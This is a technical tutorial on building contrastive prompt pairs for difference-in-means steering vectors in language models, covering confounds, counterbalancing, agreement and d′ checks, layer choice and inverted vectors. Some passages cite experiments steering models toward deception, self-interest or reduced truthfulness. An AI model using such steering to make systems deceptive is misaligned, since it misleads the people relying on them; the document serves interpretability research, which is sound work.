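Let m be the part of an activation that marks a sentence as emotional, and p the part that marks it as pleasant. The happy prompt then contains m + p, the sad one m − p, and the neutral one neither, so

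happy − sad = 2p

happy − neutral = m + p

If m (emotion in general) and p (pleasantness) are equally long and at right angles, using the neutral prompt as the negative gives a vector whose cosine similarity with p is only 0.71. Sad prompts are therefore better negatives for a pleasantness vector. They would be useless for a vector about emotion in general, because m cancels. For that vector, a researcher could use both happy and sad prompts as positives and neutral prompts as negatives, so that p cancels instead.

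The table compares five common kinds of negative for a vector about happiness.

| Negative | Example | What cancels | What remains besides happiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite concept | "The chef is sad" | Subject, template, emotion in general | Other meanings of "happy" and "sad" |
| Same prompt without the concept | "The chef is here" | Subject, template | Emotion in general |
| Unrelated text | A recipe or a news item | What most texts share | Topic, style, length, author |
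| Average over baseline words | "happy" minus the mean of 50 other words | What most words share | Everything else particular to "happy" |
| Opposing instructions | The same question after "be cheerful" and "be gloomy" | The question | The instructions' wording, and habits that go with the mood |

### Unrelated text and baseline words

Many concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge in AxBench, have no opposite, so that benchmark uses unrelated text as its negatives. Wu and colleagues took 500 concept descriptions from a public list of SAE directions and collected 72 positive and 72 negative training examples for each. For the positives, GPT-4o-mini answered randomly chosen instructions and worked the concept into each answer. For the negatives, the Gemma model they planned to steer answered other instructions normally. They used the same negatives for every concept to save money.

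These two sets differ in more than the concept. GPT-4o-mini wrote all the positive answers and Gemma wrote all the negative ones, so the vector also includes any consistent difference in style between the two models. For a programming concept, all the positive instructions are about code, compared with about 15% of the negative ones.

Sharing the negatives makes the difference in style easy to remove. If concepts A and B have the same negative mean, it cancels when we subtract one vector from the other:

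v_A − v_B = mean⁺_A − mean⁺_B

Subtracting the average of all 500 vectors from each one therefore has almost the same effect as using the other concepts' positive examples as negatives. GPT-4o-mini wrote those examples too, so its style would cancel out. The difference-in-means method in AxBench doesn't include this subtraction.

Wu and colleagues tested detection on new texts, including some that used a related word in a different sense. For steering, they had a language model rate how well each answer showed the concept, followed the instruction and read as fluent English, then combined the three ratings into a score from 0 to 2. The table gives averages over two layers in each of two models.

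| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

AxBench introduced ReFT-r1, which trains one direction for both detection and steering. In its tests, difference-in-means had the highest detection score, though the probe and ReFT-r1 were not significantly worse. Difference-in-means steered better than the sparse autoencoder but far worse than prompting.

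The word-count result makes the detection scores look less impressive. The word-count classifier uses no hidden states, yet it came within 0.03 of the best method, so most of what separates the two sets is visible in their vocabulary. Wu and colleagues say the classifier exploits statistical biases in text written by language models. All the methods used the same data, so the benchmark can't show whether difference-in-means would steer better with other negatives. *HyperSteer* (2025), which trains a network to produce steering vectors from descriptions, drops the AxBench negatives because they are meant for detection. Difference-in-means still needs negatives, because it subtracts their mean activation from that of the positives.

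An average over many baseline words works in a similar way on a smaller scale. Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, tested whether small models can tell when someone has added a vector to their hidden states. For one set of vectors, they put each of 500 concrete nouns, such as "Trumpets", into the prompt "Tell me about [word]" and read the last token. They then subtracted the average for 50 baseline words, such as "Jackets" and "Gondolas":

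v = h_trumpets − (h₁ + … + h₅₀)/50

This subtraction removes the effect of the request and whatever most nouns share. It leaves everything particular to trumpets, including brass, music and loudness. That suits a vector for trumpets, but a vector for musical instruments would need many different instruments on the positive side, so that their individual features average out. Using 50 baseline words is also better than using one, because "Trumpets" minus "Jackets" points away from jackets as well as towards trumpets. Averaging 50 words shrinks the part specific to the baseline words to about 14% of its length with one word, if the words vary independently.

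### The same prompt with and without the concept

If the positive and negative examples answer the same prompts, differences in topic largely disappear. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) describes RePS, a method that uses two responses to each prompt, one containing the concept and one neutral. It trains a vector that makes the model prefer the concept response. RePS doesn't subtract activations, but such data would also suit difference-in-means, as long as the same model writes both responses.

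Which differences count as confounds depends on the concept, so a researcher can't use one fixed list for every vector. *Public LLM Datasets on Hugging Face* lists three sets in which both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt: 994 pairs of concise and verbose answers, 1,059 of positive and negative answers, and 1,000 of formal and informal answers. Length is part of the concept in the first set, but it would be a confound in the third if formal answers tended to be longer.

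Matching the prompts more closely doesn't always make a measurable difference. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, a bachelor's thesis by Batuhan Akar, compared two ways of building an "answer in German" vector from a public set of instructions and answers. The first changed both the question and the answer from English to German, while the second changed only the answer. Akar tested each vector indirectly, by finding a short text that imitated its effect and counting how often the model then answered in German. A small Qwen model did so for 24 of 30 prompts with the first method and 25 with the second, and a small Gemma model did so for 16 of 30 with both. Thirty prompts are too few to detect a modest difference.

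### Opposites and opposing instructions

An opposite is a good negative only if the positive and negative prompts also match in wording. Hahami and colleagues built a second set of vectors for 500 abstract concepts, such as betrayal. They report using 20 positive and 20 negative sentences per concept in the main text, but 10 of each in an appendix. Language models wrote most of the sentences.

The example in their instructions to GPT-4.1-mini has two problems. Its concept is Fibonacci numbers, the sequence in which each number is the sum of the previous two. Eight of the ten positive sentences name Fibonacci, but four of the ten negative ones do too, usually to point out that something else is not a Fibonacci sequence. Subtraction therefore removes about half of the word's contribution. Six of the negative sentences also contain "not", "no" or "cannot", and none of the positive ones do, so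 the vector would also point away from negation. A negative such as "Each value is double the one before it" avoids both problems.

The experiments don't show whether such flaws matter. In the main test, the model had to pick out which of several sentences had received the vector, and it could in principle do that whatever the vector represented.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* includes an example pair that also uses negation. In one prompt the speaker is happy because it is sunny, and in the other the speaker is not happy because it is raining. The mood, the weather and the word "not" all change. If both prompts mentioned rain and the second said "sad" instead of "not happy", only the mood would change.

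A researcher can give the model opposing system prompts, as Hundia and colleagues did, instead of writing opposite sentences. Researchers at Anthropic (Chen and colleagues, 2025, not the Chen group discussed earlier) introduced this procedure under the name persona vectors. *PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used it for ten personality traits, such as outgoing and solitary.

The procedure starts from a short description of the trait, such as "excessive agreeableness and flattery" for sycophancy (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). A language model turns the description into five pairs of system prompts, each with one prompt that brings out the trait and one that suppresses it. It also writes 40 questions that are likely to reveal the trait. The target model answers 20 of them under both kinds of system prompt. The vector is the difference between the average activations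 of the two sets of answers. The other 20 questions are used to test the vector.

Both sides contain the same questions and a system prompt, so neither the topic nor the presence of an instruction should end up in the vector. The content of the instructions can still end up there, because the model attends to them while it writes. The vector can also pick up habits that often go with the trait. Feng and colleagues found that their vectors for "nervous" and "careless" had a positive similarity, which they attribute to texts that link anxiety with poor attention. Adding more questions would not remove such a link, because the model would act nervous in the same way each time.

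The method also depends on the model following both instructions. On a 0–100 scale, steering raised the outgoing score from 45.4 to 97.7, but the self-interested score only from 7.7 to 20.8. Feng and colleagues attribute this to safety training, which may make the model harder to steer. Alternatively, the model may have failed to follow the system prompts too, so its "self-interested" answers contained little self-interest and gave a weak vector. Scoring the answers before computing the vector would show which explanation is right.

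The quality of the system prompts had a fairly small effect. On a personality test for Llama-3-8B, vectors scored 9.60 when Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the prompts and 8.93 when a Qwen model with about one billion parameters wrote them. Prompting the model to show the trait, without a vector, scored 8.39. Even a very small model seems able to write usable prompt pairs for broad personality traits.

### Balancing the words in a factual edit

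The vector from the pair "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Italy" includes the difference between the two countries. A second pair, in which the statement with "Italy" is true and the one with "France" is false, can remove that difference. Let F and I be the contributions of the words "France" and "Italy", and let truth again contribute +t to a true statement and −t to a false one.

| Positive | Negative | Difference |
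|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Paris is in Italy | F − I + 2t |
| Rome is in Italy | Rome is in France | I − F + 2t |
| | Mean of the two pairs | 2t |

This counterbalancing puts Paris, Rome, France and Italy on each side exactly once, so a classifier that only counts words can't tell the sides apart. The words cancel completely only if the balance is exact. With three French cities and one Italian one, the mean would still contain half of F − I.

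With more countries, the researcher can rotate the wrong answers, placing Paris in Italy, Rome in Japan and Tokyo in France, so that each country appears once in a true statement and once in a false one. Marks and Tegmark drew wrong countries at random in the right proportions, which gives this balance only on average. *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026), a study of model behaviour that doesn't compute vectors, extends this balance by testing all 870 ordered pairs of 30 words, so that each word plays each role equally often. It also groups the results by role instead of by word.

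The calculation assumes that "France" contributes the same amount after "Paris" as after "Rome", which may not be true in real models because later layers respond to combinations of words. Counterbalancing removes what each word contributes on its own but keeps everything that depends on the combination of city and country, which includes more than truth. In the table, both true statements also match a capital with its country, so the vector might represent that relationship instead of truth. Adding pairs about Lyon and Milan, which are not capitals, would make that less likely. Associations specific to one city and country should contribute less to the vector as the number of cities grows.

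The link between truth and probability is harder to remove. In *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026), each vector averages 80 differences between right and wrong answers, with the right answer always on the positive side. Vectors from questions where the model gave the right answer a higher probability still pointed the opposite way from vectors where it gave the wrong answer a higher probability. The comparison shows the vectors along only two directions, chosen from the same data, so the full vectors may be less opposed than they look. Even so, it is a strong warning that a vector built from correct labels can track which answer the model finds more probable instead of which is true.

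Negated statements can help, because there the false statement is usually the likelier one. Take "Paris is not in Italy" as the positive prompt and "Paris is not in France" as the negative one, and let q be the contribution of being the likelier statement. The two pairs about Paris then give

ordinary pair: F − I + 2t + q

negated pair: I − F + 2t − q

Their mean is again 2t. The word "not" cancels within the negated pair, and the countries and the probability cancel between the two pairs. In practice, the contributions of probability may not be exactly equal, so some of q could remain. The result also depends on the layer. Poulis and colleagues found that much of the truth signal in early layers reverses under negation, so that part would cancel along with q. In later layers, more of the signal keeps its direction and would survive.

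### Varying the pairs

Even perfectly balanced pairs can give a narrow vector if they are all alike. If every statement has the form "[city] is in [country]", the vector may capture truth only in that template, just as a vector from one prompt format can be partly specific to that format. The topic, wording and template should therefore vary between pairs but stay the same within each pair. One pair could be about Lyon, the next could begin "If you visit Osaka, you will be in", and another could contrast "A salmon is a fish" with "A salmon is a bird".

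A researcher who has a set of topics and a set of templates can combine every topic with every template. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) does this for a vector that represents refusing a request. It follows each of 100 harmless instructions with 100 different refusals on the positive side and 100 different agreements on the negative side, which makes 10,000 prompts per side. Each instruction therefore appears equally often on both sides.

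Those 10,000 prompts reuse only 100 refusals and 100 agreements, so averaging reduces noise from their wording by a factor of about 10, not the 100 you would get from 10,000 independent examples. If most of the refusals began with the same phrase, repeating them with more instructions wouldn't reduce that phrase's effect on the vector.

When the prompts in a pair differ by a single word, the two words should be alike in other respects. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) builds 50 pairs for each of 23 concepts and changes only the intended attribute, controlling for properties such as part of speech, word form and word frequency. If the positive words were common, like "happy", and the negative words rare, like "lachrymose", the direction would mix emotion with word frequency.

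### Checking pairs from a language model

Language models can easily write hundreds of pairs, but patterns in their writing can become confounds. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (Ekin and Gandelsman, 2026) gives an example from image generation. The pairs for an age vector might contrast "a young woman" with "an old man". The resulting vector made people in the pictures look older and also changed their gender.

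They asked the language model for balanced pairs, such as a young person and an old person, and read the state only at the words that express the concept. These changes gave a cleaner edit, but the example combines them, so it doesn't show how much each one helped. In a model that processes text from left to right, reading the state at "old" would be enough to exclude gender in "an old man", because "man" comes later, but not in "the man is old", where "man" comes first.

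The instructions to the language model can prevent some of these problems. In *AutoLexSteer*, GPT-4o writes each pair as two lists of clues, one for each of two related words, under strict rules. The clues mustn't include either word or a simple variant of it. Both lists must come from the same field of meaning and share two or three clues, and each needs four or five clues that fit only its own word. The lists should also match in style, length and difficulty.

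A language model may not follow such rules, so the finished text needs checking. Length is easy to check by comparing the average word count on each side. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) found that hallucinated answers in the HaluEval dataset averaged 11.2 words and accurate ones 2.3.

Namjoo and colleagues also looked for less obvious cues in TruthfulQA, which pairs right and wrong answers to questions about common misconceptions. Their classifier never saw the questions, only six simple features of each answer, including its length and how many hedging words and negations it used. In tests that never split a pair between training and test data, it got 68.9% right, which fell to 62.5% without the negation count. A difference-in-means vector from these answers could easily contain negation as well as truth, although the researchers didn't compute any vectors.

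Their remedy is to remove the pairs that contribute most to the problem. To score a pair, the method takes the features that differ in the same direction as they do across the whole dataset, multiplies the size of each difference by the classifier's weight for that feature, and adds up the results. It removes the pair with the highest score, retrains the classifier and repeats, then at the end puts back any pairs that turn out to be harmless. This left 476 of the 790 TruthfulQA pairs and lowered the classifier's AUROC from 0.715 to 0.528, close to guessing. Under the simple signal-to-noise model, removing that many pairs leaves about 29% more random noise in the average, which is usually acceptable if it removes a confound.

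Checking six features won't catch a repeated phrase or a difference in tone. To find repeated phrases, the researcher can train a classifier on word and phrase counts from half of the pairs, test it on the rest, and look at which words and phrases it relies on. A high score is acceptable when the two sides are meant to differ in vocabulary, as with French and English, but if a classifier for honesty relies on "Certainly!", the pairs need rewriting. To check tone, a reader who doesn't know which side each text comes from can rate its politeness, confidence and enthusiasm. The average ratings for the two sides should be close.

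### Can a search find better prompts?

A computer can also search for input text that produces a chosen activation. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* mainly uses this search to imitate existing vectors rather than create new ones. Akar first built a German vector from ordinary German and English examples, then searched for 20 tokens that, when appended to an English prompt, would have the same effect as adding the vector.

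The search starts from a row of x's. At each of 250 steps, it uses gradients to find promising replacements for individual tokens, tries 512 candidates and keeps the best one. The quantity it minimises is

L(s) = Σₗ Σₚ ‖aₗ,ₚ(x, s) − tₗ,ₚ‖²

Here a is the activation when the added text s follows the prompt x, and t is the activation when the researcher adds the steering vector instead. The sum covers four layers l and every template token p between the prompt and the answer.

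In Gemma-2-2B, adding the original vector produced German answers to 27 of 30 prompts, and adding the optimised texts produced them for 26. Akar then turned the texts back into a vector. For each prompt, Akar subtracted the activations without the added text from the activations with it, then averaged the differences over the 30 prompts. The negatives here are the "same prompt without the concept" kind, with the optimised text supplying the concept in the positives.

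The recovered vector worked for 24 of the 30 prompts, slightly fewer than the original. That result may overstate how well it works, because Akar tested it on the same prompts that produced it, whereas the original vector came from other data. Separate vectors for each prompt worked for only 19, which fits the idea that averaging removes noise specific to one prompt. The thesis shows that input text can largely reproduce a steering vector's effect for German, but gives no evidence that optimised prompts make better vectors than ordinary pairs.

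## How can a set of pairs be checked, and how many are enough?

A researcher can check a set of pairs before steering a model, using the activations used to compute the concept vector. Three measures are especially useful.

Directional agreement is the average cosine similarity between each pair's difference vector and the concept vector v:

agreement = (1/N) Σᵢ cos(dᵢ, v)

It is 1 if all the difference vectors point the same way and close to 0 if they have little in common.

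The discriminability index, d′, measures how far apart the two classes lie along v. The researcher takes the dot product of every activation with v, which gives a set of positive scores P⁺ and a set of negative scores P⁻, and then computes

d′ = |mean(P⁺) − mean(P⁻)| / √(½(var(P⁺) + var(P⁻)))

If both sets of scores follow bell curves with the same spread, the best threshold sorts 69% of the activations correctly when d′ is 1, 84% when it is 2 and 93% when it is 3.

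Split-half agreement is the cosine similarity between two vectors, each computed from a different half of the pairs:

r = cos(v_A, v_B)

It shows how much the vector depends on which pairs the researcher happened to collect.

The measures can disagree. In the made-up example about gardening, baking and cycling, the vector steers perfectly but detects poorly. Directional agreement and split-half agreement are both 1, but d′ is only about 1 because the topics spread the scores out.

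A confound raises all three, so high scores don't show that the pairs share the intended concept.

### Why the test pairs must be new

The researcher should compute directional agreement and d′ on held-out pairs, which were not used to compute v. Otherwise even meaningless pairs get a positive score.

If the difference vectors from N pairs are pure noise, with equal lengths and random directions, each still has a cosine similarity of about 1/√N with v, because v is an average that includes it. That is 0.32 for 10 pairs and 0.14 for 50, whereas new pairs of the same kind would average 0. In the earlier example with a signal of 1, noise of 6 and 50 pairs, the cosine similarity is 0.22 on the original pairs and 0.13 on new ones.

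The effect on d′ can be much larger. If 50 "positive" and 50 "negative" activations are drawn from the same cloud of random points in D dimensions, their means still differ slightly by chance. Because v points exactly along that difference, d′ comes out at about √(2D/N), where N is the 50 activations in each class. With 4,096 dimensions that is 12.8, although there is no concept at all. The real inflation is smaller, because real activations vary mostly along far fewer directions and matching cancels some of the variation. But even if the activations varied equally along only 60 directions, d′ would be about 1.5. On new activations it would be close to 0. Leaving out the absolute value on held-out pairs also helps, because a direction that ranks the classes the wrong way round then gets a negative score.

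Trained classifiers have the same problem. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis by Joschka Braun, the direction from linear discriminant analysis (a classifier that takes the spread of each class into account) fully separated the positive and negative activations even in a dataset that was hard to steer. But Braun plotted the same 1,000 activations he had trained the classifier on, and each activation has 4,096 numbers. With so many numbers per activation, a clean split on the training data is weak evidence that the direction captures the behaviour.

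For split-half agreement, each half serves as held-out data for the other, so the halves mustn't share any pairs. They shouldn't share swapped words either. If "France" replaces "Italy" in both halves, the two vectors will agree partly because of those two words. Where possible, pairs with the same swapped words, subject or template should therefore stay in the same half. If every pair swaps "happy" for "sad", both halves will share those words, so the researcher needs some extra test pairs with words such as "cheerful" and "gloomy".

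### How many pairs are enough

Split-half agreement gives a direct estimate. Under the simple model of signal and noise, if two halves have a cosine similarity of r, the vector from all the pairs has an accuracy of

√(2r / (1 + r))

Accuracy here means the cosine similarity between the computed vector and the one that unlimited pairs of the same kind would give, which would include any confound in those pairs. The table shows what different values of r imply.

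| Split-half agreement | Accuracy of the full vector | Pairs needed for an accuracy of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.68 | about 11 times as many |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | about 4.6 times as many |
| 0.7 | 0.91 | about twice as many |
| 0.8 | 0.94 | about 1.2 times as many |
| 0.9 | 0.97 | already enough |

A researcher with 50 pairs and a split-half agreement of 0.5 would thus need about 230 pairs. A single random split can be misleading, so averaging the agreement over many splits is better.

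*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) and Braun's longer thesis describe experiments on 36 multiple-choice datasets from the collection that Tan and colleagues used. Each dataset covers one behaviour, such as preferring a small reward now to a larger one later. The researchers recorded Llama-2-7B-Chat's activations at layer 13, at the answer letter or word.

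In a thesis, Braun compared vectors computed from random subsets of pairs with a reference vector computed from 500 pairs. For most datasets, the cosine similarity passed 0.9 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150. Braun then used 250 pairs for the main experiments.

These figures are somewhat too high because each subset was part of the full set it was compared with. Even with pure noise, a vector from 100 pairs would have a cosine similarity of about 0.45 with the vector from all 500. Under the simple model, if a vector from 100 pairs has a similarity of 0.9 with the full-set vector, vectors from two separate sets of 100 pairs would have a similarity of only about 0.76. The accuracy would be about 0.87 with 100 pairs and 0.94 with 250.

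The number of pairs needed also depends heavily on the kind of pair. Zeng and colleagues built text vectors from pairs that all swapped the same two words or phrases, and these had a split-half agreement of at least 0.91 with 50 pairs in each half. Braun also tried pairs in which an instruction encouraged the behaviour in one prompt and discouraged it in the other, and took activations at the last token before the answer. In most datasets, 10 of these pairs were enough to produce a vector with a similarity above 0.95 to the reference vector.

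The vectors from these instructions didn't steer better overall, even though they seemed to need far fewer pairs. The instructions probably gave the pairs something in common besides the concept, such as their wording, which made the vectors stable without making them more useful.

### Do agreement and separation predict steering?

In the multiple-choice datasets, directional agreement and d′ both predicted how well steering worked. Braun and colleagues computed a vector from 250 pairs for each dataset and added it to the model on 500 other questions. For each question, they measured how much steering raised the score of the answer showing the behaviour, relative to the other answer. Datasets with higher directional agreement or a higher d′ had larger average effects and fewer questions on which steering backfired.

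Steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of the questions overall, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets. In the six datasets that were easiest to steer, the share was between 9.5% and 22.5%, depending on the type of prompt. In the six hardest, it was around half.

Braun measured agreement and d′ on the training pairs, which can inflate both. But inflation is unlikely to explain why agreement predicted steering, because pure noise gives an agreement of only 0.06 with 250 pairs, and every dataset had the same number of pairs.

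Sampling noise is also unlikely to explain why some datasets steered badly. Braun's thesis reports that a single difference vector was about twice as long as the average vector in the most steerable datasets, and more than four times as long in the least steerable ones. In the simple model, a factor of four means the noise is about four times the signal, and 250 pairs still give an accuracy of 0.97. The average was therefore stable in most cases, and more pairs of the same kind would not have helped much.

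Braun's explanation is that the model doesn't represent some behaviours along a single direction, so one fixed vector can't produce them reliably. A stable average can also contain something other than the behaviour, such as a confound in the questions. The first explanation calls for a more flexible steering method and the second for better pairs, but low agreement alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

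Braun tried to improve the training prompts by varying three features: whether the prompt already included the answer, whether it began with an instruction about the behaviour, and whether it included five worked examples. This gave seven types of prompt. For the same behaviour, vectors from different prompt types had cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86.

Random noise can't account for the lowest values, because two vectors for the same direction, each with an accuracy of 0.95, should have a similarity of about 0.90. The position where the researchers read the activations probably explains part of the difference. At that position, the model is about to choose an answer if the prompt leaves it out, but about to write what follows the answer if the prompt includes it.

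The seven types nevertheless steered about equally well on average, and the same datasets tended to be easy or hard for all of them. Results on individual questions were much less consistent across types, and some types tended to work on the questions where others failed. Steering had the opposite of the intended effect on 29% to 43% of questions, depending on the type. All the tests used the same format as one of the seven types, which may have favoured that type.

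The thesis concludes that better training data can't fix unreliable steering, but its evidence supports only the narrower claim that adding instructions, examples or answers to the same questions doesn't fix it. A flaw in those questions would affect all seven types, so testing whether better pairs help would require new questions about the same behaviours.

### A study that found no link

By contrast, Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, found a correlation of only −0.045 (p = 0.756) between what they call vector separation and steering performance. They tested 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, ranging from double spacing to deception and impersonating Marie Curie. With only 50 behaviours, the data are compatible with true correlations from about −0.32 to 0.24. The true correlation could therefore be weak, but not as strong as the 0.76 that Bhattarai and Alhanai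 found for their signal-to-noise ratio.

The studies may not have measured the same thing, though. Bas and Novak first describe separation as the average difference between positive and negative activations, but their list of statistical tests describes it as the difference in trait scores between the two sets of examples. If they used trait scores, they measured how strongly the example texts showed the behaviour rather than how the activations were arranged.

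Even if they used activations, the measure differs from d′ because it doesn't divide by the spread, and leftover noise can make a raw difference longer.

The studies also measured success differently. Braun and colleagues measured how much steering changed the model's preference, while Bas and Novak used the average trait score of the steered answers. By that second measure, a model that is already agreeable scores high for agreeableness even if steering does nothing. Bas and Novak's result is a good reason not to choose pairs just because their activations are far apart, but it is weak evidence about directional agreement or d′.

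The kind of behaviour mattered more in Bas and Novak's tests. Steering scored 90.8 out of 100 on personality traits and 51.4 on public figures, while prompting the same model scored 87.9 and 89.1. They suggest that steering can strengthen a tendency but does not readily supply the knowledge needed to imitate a particular person.

They also varied the number of examples, and plotted the result for one behaviour, a vegan persona. With few examples, the trait score peaked at a low steering strength. With more examples, it kept rising as the steering got stronger, and the quality of the text held up for longer. (*What Can We Actually Steer?*, discussed earlier, reports the same finding and seems to describe the same experiments.)

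The simple model predicts this pattern. Steering at strength α adds α times the concept and α times the leftover noise, which has length σ/√N. With ten times as many pairs, a researcher can steer about three times as hard before adding the same amount of noise. One persona is not enough to show how general the pattern is, but small tests at a fixed strength could easily miss the benefit of extra pairs.

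### Choosing a layer without trying them all

d′ can also help to choose the layer. The usual method is to steer at every layer with several strengths and keep the best combination, which is slow because each combination requires new answers. d′ needs only the activations that the researcher has already collected.

Hundia and colleagues tested this on their five behaviours and three models. They compared a full search of 22 layers at five strengths, which takes 110 steered runs, with two shortcuts. Steering only at the layer with the highest d′ takes five runs, and trying the three layers with the highest d′ takes 15. The table shows the median share of the best layer's improvement that each shortcut achieved across behaviours and models.

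| Where they read the activations | Highest layer | Best of the top three |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, answer letter | 83% | 97% |
| Open-ended, average over the response | 89% | 100% |
| Open-ended, last prompt token | 80% | 99% |
| Open-ended, last response token | 33% | 90% |

Trying three layers is safer than trusting one. For hallucination in Llama, with vectors from the last prompt token, the highest layer scored 0.44 and the top three reached 0.60, still far below the best layer's 0.97.

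The training pairs are a smaller problem here than when d′ is used to judge a dataset's quality, because every layer has the same number of pairs. A more serious problem is that Hundia and colleagues didn't compare d′ with a simpler rule, such as always trying three middle layers. Such a rule might achieve much of the same gain, since middle layers often steer well.

They also tested whether they could tell from activations if steering had worked on a particular answer. After the model answered, they ran the question and answer through it again without steering, and checked which side of the midpoint between the classes the activation fell on. In multiple choice, this matched the actual answer almost perfectly for the three behaviours where d′ was between about 5 and 10. For the other two, where d′ was between 1.7 and 2.5, the match was close to chance. In open-ended text the method was inconsistent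 even when the vector steered well, so it can't replace reading the answers.

### Directions that detect a concept but steer the wrong way

A vector that detects a concept well can reduce that concept when added to a model's activations. Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, found such vectors in the outputs of individual attention heads. They computed a difference-in-means vector for each head, using five concepts and three models. They kept the heads whose vectors separated positive from negative examples well, then steered one head at a time.

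In Qwen 2.5 14B, for example, one head's vector detected wealth-seeking with an AUROC of 0.97, but adding more of it made the model's answers less wealth-seeking. Its average effect is reversed, so subtracting the vector strengthens the concept. In Braun's backfiring questions, by contrast, a vector with a positive average effect often fails on individual questions.

Torop and colleagues selected three inverted vectors for each combination of model and concept, 45 in total, along with 45 that worked normally. Because they searched for the inverted vectors, we can conclude that these exist in every combination, but not how common they are.

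A head's output affects the answer only through later parts of the model, which might explain the reversal. Suppose one head becomes active when a text is about money, and its output causes a later layer to make the model more cautious. The head's output would then be a reliable sign of wealth-seeking, but increasing it would produce more caution. The experiments don't establish whether this is the cause.

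The researchers can find the right sign without generating any text. They add the vector to one head while the model reads a question, and check whether the activations of later heads move towards or away from the concept, as measured by those heads' own vectors. If the activations move away on average, the researchers reverse the sign. This rule classified 81% of the 90 selected vectors correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

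They then applied the rule to Inference-Time Intervention, a method that steers many of the best-detecting heads at once. The rule improved the results in 27 of 30 tests, which suggests that inverted vectors aren't rare among these heads. In Gemma 3 12B, an attempt to make the model less truthful with the original method raised its truthfulness score from 0.71 to 0.75. With the corrected signs, the score fell to 0.65.

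Most of the vectors discussed so far act on the residual stream instead of single heads. The experiments don't show how often whole-layer vectors are inverted, but steering in both directions on a few questions is an easy way to check.

### Why successful steering does not identify the concept

Very different vectors can steer a model in the same way. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give a short argument for this. For small changes, the effect of steering on the model's output scores is roughly

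o(h + αv) ≈ o(h) + αJv

where J is a matrix that describes how each output score responds to each number in the hidden state. If there is a direction v₀ that has no effect on the output, so that Jv₀ = 0, then

J(v + v₀) = Jv

and adding v₀ to the steering vector changes nothing that anyone could observe in the output. Any multiple of v₀ works too, so infinitely many vectors have the same effect. For example, if the output depends only on the first of two numbers, the vectors (1, 0) and (1, 5) steer identically, although their cosine similarity is only 0.20.

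The argument works only if some direction has no effect on the model's output for any prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath support this by showing that activations in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct vary mainly along about 60 of 4,096 directions. But pushing activations along a direction in which they rarely vary can still affect the output. The two researchers acknowledge that they didn't verify that such directions have no effect.

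They also tested the idea on five traits, including politeness and truthfulness, in two models. For each trait, they computed a vector from 50 pairs and added random vectors at right angles to it. Automatic classifiers then scored the answers with and without the random vectors. The average difference was less than 0.2 standard deviations for every trait, which the researchers count as negligible.

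However, the model's output did change. In a separate test, adding a random vector as long as v moved the next-token scores 54% to 105% as far as steering with v did. The paper emphasises that replacing v with a random vector moved the scores even further. This would be expected even if the added vector had its full effect, because replacing v removes one influence and adds another. If the two influences are equally strong and independent, adding the random vector should move the scores about 71% as far as replacing v does. In the Qwen model, it moved them 67% to 73% as far.

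The experiments therefore support a weaker claim than the proof does. Many vectors produce a similar amount of one trait, but their other effects on the output can differ a lot. Even this weaker claim limits what a steering test can prove, and it fits the results for Braun's seven types of prompt and for Zeng and colleagues' mixtures with a random direction.

This matters for a claim that the vector is how the model represents politeness, though it may not matter to someone who only wants politer answers.

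Building several sets of pairs independently gives better evidence. If sets with different words, templates and topics give vectors that agree about as closely as their accuracies allow, the vectors are less likely to reflect a confound in any one set. A confound shared by all the sets would still go unnoticed.

Measuring other traits can reveal side effects that a test of the intended trait misses. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, computed difference-in-means vectors for 67 behaviours in three models and used a language model to score the steered answers on all 67. Between 15 and 20 of the vectors in each model failed to change their own behaviour reliably. The remaining vectors significantly changed about 22 to 33 other behaviours each, on average. The typical side effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a 1-to-4 scale, compared with about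 0.007 for random directions.

Many of these side effects followed one pattern, in which the model became either more detailed or more concise. This could come from confounds in the pairs, if the positive examples tended to be more detailed, or from real links between behaviours in the model. Comparing vectors is a poor substitute for testing, because the cosine similarity between two behaviours' vectors explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and the best adjusted version explained 23%. Any such measure gives a single value for each pair of behaviours, but the side effects often depend on which of the two is steered. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model admit uncertainty more often, while steering towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough.

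### An order for the checks

It makes sense to start with the checks that cost least, since a failure often means rewriting the pairs and starting again.

1. Check the text for unintended differences in length, wording and tone before running the model.
2. Set aside about a fifth of the pairs, keeping pairs with the same swapped words or template together. Reserve some with entirely new wording.
3. Compute split-half agreement on the remaining pairs. If it is below about 0.8, add pairs or find out which word swaps cause the disagreement.
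4. Compute directional agreement and d′ on part of the reserved pairs at each layer, and keep the three layers with the highest d′. If agreement is high but d′ is low, the vector may still steer well.
5. Compute d′ again on the pairs with new wording. A sharp drop suggests that the vector depends on the original words or template.
6. Steer at the three chosen layers with several strengths, both adding and subtracting the vector. Include random vectors of the same length as a control, and report how often steering backfires as well as the average effect.
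7. Score the steered answers for length, fluency and a few traits that should not change. If one of them changes, compare the two sides of the original pairs for the same difference, and rebuild the pairs if it is there.

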